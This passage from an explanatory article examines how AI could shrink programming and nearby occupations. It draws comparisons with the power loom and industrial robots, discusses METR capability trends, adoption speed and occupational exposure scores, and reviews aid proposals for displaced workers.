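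Their model predicts that AI will partly reverse this pattern and favour occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) says the forecast covers five to ten years and that demand would fall most for jobs requiring average education. The forecast is about shares of the workforce, so the share of manual jobs could rise even if their number does not.

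The reversal began before generative AI. In the historical data, technologies that could do manual tasks reduced employment throughout the century, while those that could do cognitive tasks were associated with job growth until the 1960s and job losses afterwards. The forecast assumes that AI will mainly take over cognitive tasks that need little experience, and the fall in junior hiring fits that assumption. Programming differs from the predicted pattern in that most programmers are men.

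Liu and colleagues also found that a technology does less harm when its effects are concentrated in a few of an occupation's tasks. Suppose two jobs each consist of ten equal tasks. In the first job, a machine does a tenth of the work in every task. In the second, a machine does all of one task and none of the others. Average exposure is 10% in both jobs, but workers in the second can move all their effort to the tasks the machine doesn't do, so demand for them should hold up better.

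Early coding assistants were closer to the second machine, because they mostly helped with writing code. Agents also test programs, fix errors and review changes, which exposes more of the job to automation. In the study's most extreme case, automatic switching replaced telephone operators almost entirely.

### How fast AI is improving and spreading

Between 1803, when William Horrocks patented his power loom, and 1860, the speed of looms doubled about every 23 years. AI is improving much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the AI evaluation group METR measure the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. They find that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour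 in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The two rates measure different things, since a loom that runs twice as fast makes twice as much cloth, but a firm's output does not double when a model can handle tasks twice as long. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer or person can check, which much everyday work lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure has been rising, but much more slowly than the projections.

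Employers also take time to adopt a tool that works. Seventeen years after Horrocks' patent, Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, alongside 240,000 hand weavers. The number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe took about seven years to double. By comparison, Raymond and Dillon found that 62% of the large firms they studied had bought Copilot within two and a half years of its launch for large firms.

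Later improvements can spread even faster. A software company can often sell a customer a better AI model under an existing contract, whereas a mill owner who wanted a faster loom had to buy a new machine.

The speed of decline matters because retirement can shrink an occupation only gradually. In a trade with 1,000 workers whose ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career, about 25 retire each year. If the trade needs at most 25 fewer workers each year, employers can avoid dismissals by hiring nobody. At that rate, about 6,000 of the 240,000 hand weavers of 1831 would have retired each year, but the trade lost an average of more than 10,000 a year until 1850. The number of American coders is still growing, so programming is far from this limit. If employment began to shrink by more than a few percent a year, a hiring freeze alone would not protect current programmers.

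### How many other jobs AI can do

AI can do parts of many jobs at once, whereas a power loom could only weave and an industrial robot is of little use in a hospital ward or a law office. Quartz cites an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work of about 80% of American workers.

This breadth threatens both ways workers have recovered from automation. One is the new-task effect. In the chair workshop, designing and programming created three new jobs, but an AI system might have done much of that work.

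Displaced workers also moved to other occupations, but the occupations programmers would most obviously move to are exposed to AI as well. On a scale where the most exposed occupation scores 100, Digital Planet gives software developers 89.5, data scientists 96.9, information security analysts 95.8 and project managers 87.5. It also projects job losses of 26% to 55% in occupations that involve building or studying AI, the kind of new jobs that optimists expect to grow.

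Programmers' high scores for ability to cope with job loss do not account for AI affecting a whole group of related occupations together. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that their evidence comes mainly from local job losses, after which related occupations remained stable. If AI affected those occupations too, the number of vacancies might matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

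The main reply is that firms adopt tools slowly and that people still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. Because of these bottlenecks, releases of finished software have grown much more slowly than the amount of code written. Similar bottlenecks could preserve work in neighbouring occupations, at least until AI agents can do more of the checking.

AI also remains largely unable to do some kinds of work. Liu and colleagues found that tasks involving personal contact had little exposure to new technology throughout the period they studied. Some young Americans are already choosing such work. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that applications to one teacher-training company rose 30% in 2026, and that many applicants feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. Enrolment is falling in computer science and rising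 in health courses, though AI is not the only cause. By contrast, young people in German regions with many robots moved from apprenticeships to universities.

Moving to safer work may mean accepting lower pay. Digital Planet classifies 38% of American workers as safe from AI and describes their jobs as the country's lowest-paid. If many people moved into these jobs, they could push wages down further, as happened when too many people took up hand weaving.

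### Help for people who lose work to AI

Some factory workers received retraining and longer benefits through Trade Adjustment Assistance. Programmers replaced by AI would not have qualified even before the programme lapsed, because it covered only jobs lost to foreign trade. Ordinary unemployment insurance does not depend on the cause of the layoff, but states cap the weekly payment, so it replaces a smaller share of a programmer's salary than of a typical factory wage.

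Several current proposals would start by collecting better information. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Digital Planet also wants companies to disclose how AI affects their workforce. Such reports would help economists, but making aid depend on them would repeat a weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance, because officials would again have to decide what caused each job loss.

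Digital Planet recommends updating unemployment and other benefits to account for AI, and linking any public incentives for adopting AI to retraining and job protection. Such a link would resemble the dockworkers' agreement in New York, under which a charge on each ton of cargo paid for guaranteed wages. Both are ways to give workers affected by automation some of the savings. The dockworkers could insist on this because employers needed their cooperation, but programmers would have to rely on legislators.

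Politics may make federal aid harder to secure. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found in *The political geography of AI exposure* that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, so support for aid could divide along party lines. If aid were based on need, programmers would also have a weaker claim than other office workers. Manning and colleagues suggest using their measure to direct aid to people who would find it hardest to recover. About 6.1 million workers are both highly exposed and poorly placed to cope. Most are in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86% are women.

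Most of these measures would do little for graduates who have not found a first job, the people who have lost most in programming so far. They have no employer to pay severance, do not appear in layoff reports, and often have too little recent work to qualify for unemployment benefits. Training for industries that are already hiring could reach them, because it can be open to people who have not lost a job.
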